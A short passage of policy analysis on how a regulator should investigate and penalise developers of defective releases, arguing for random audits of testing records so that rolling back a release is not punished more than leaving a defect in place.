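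The distinction disappears if the regulator investigates only after a reversal. A developer that had skipped its tests would then know that reversing the release would expose this, while leaving the defect in place might not, so the $2 million would become a penalty for reversing. The same applies to the questions the regulator asks after a threshold is crossed, even if it asks them politely. To avoid this, the regulator also has to check the testing records of randomly chosen releases, so that a developer that leaves a release in place is about as likely to be inspected as one that reverses it.

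A developer that overrode a specific warning, or repeated a failure it had promised to prevent, also deserves less leniency than one that encountered an unfamiliar fault. If a defect could do permanent harm within hours, even a fast rollback should earn the developer little credit.
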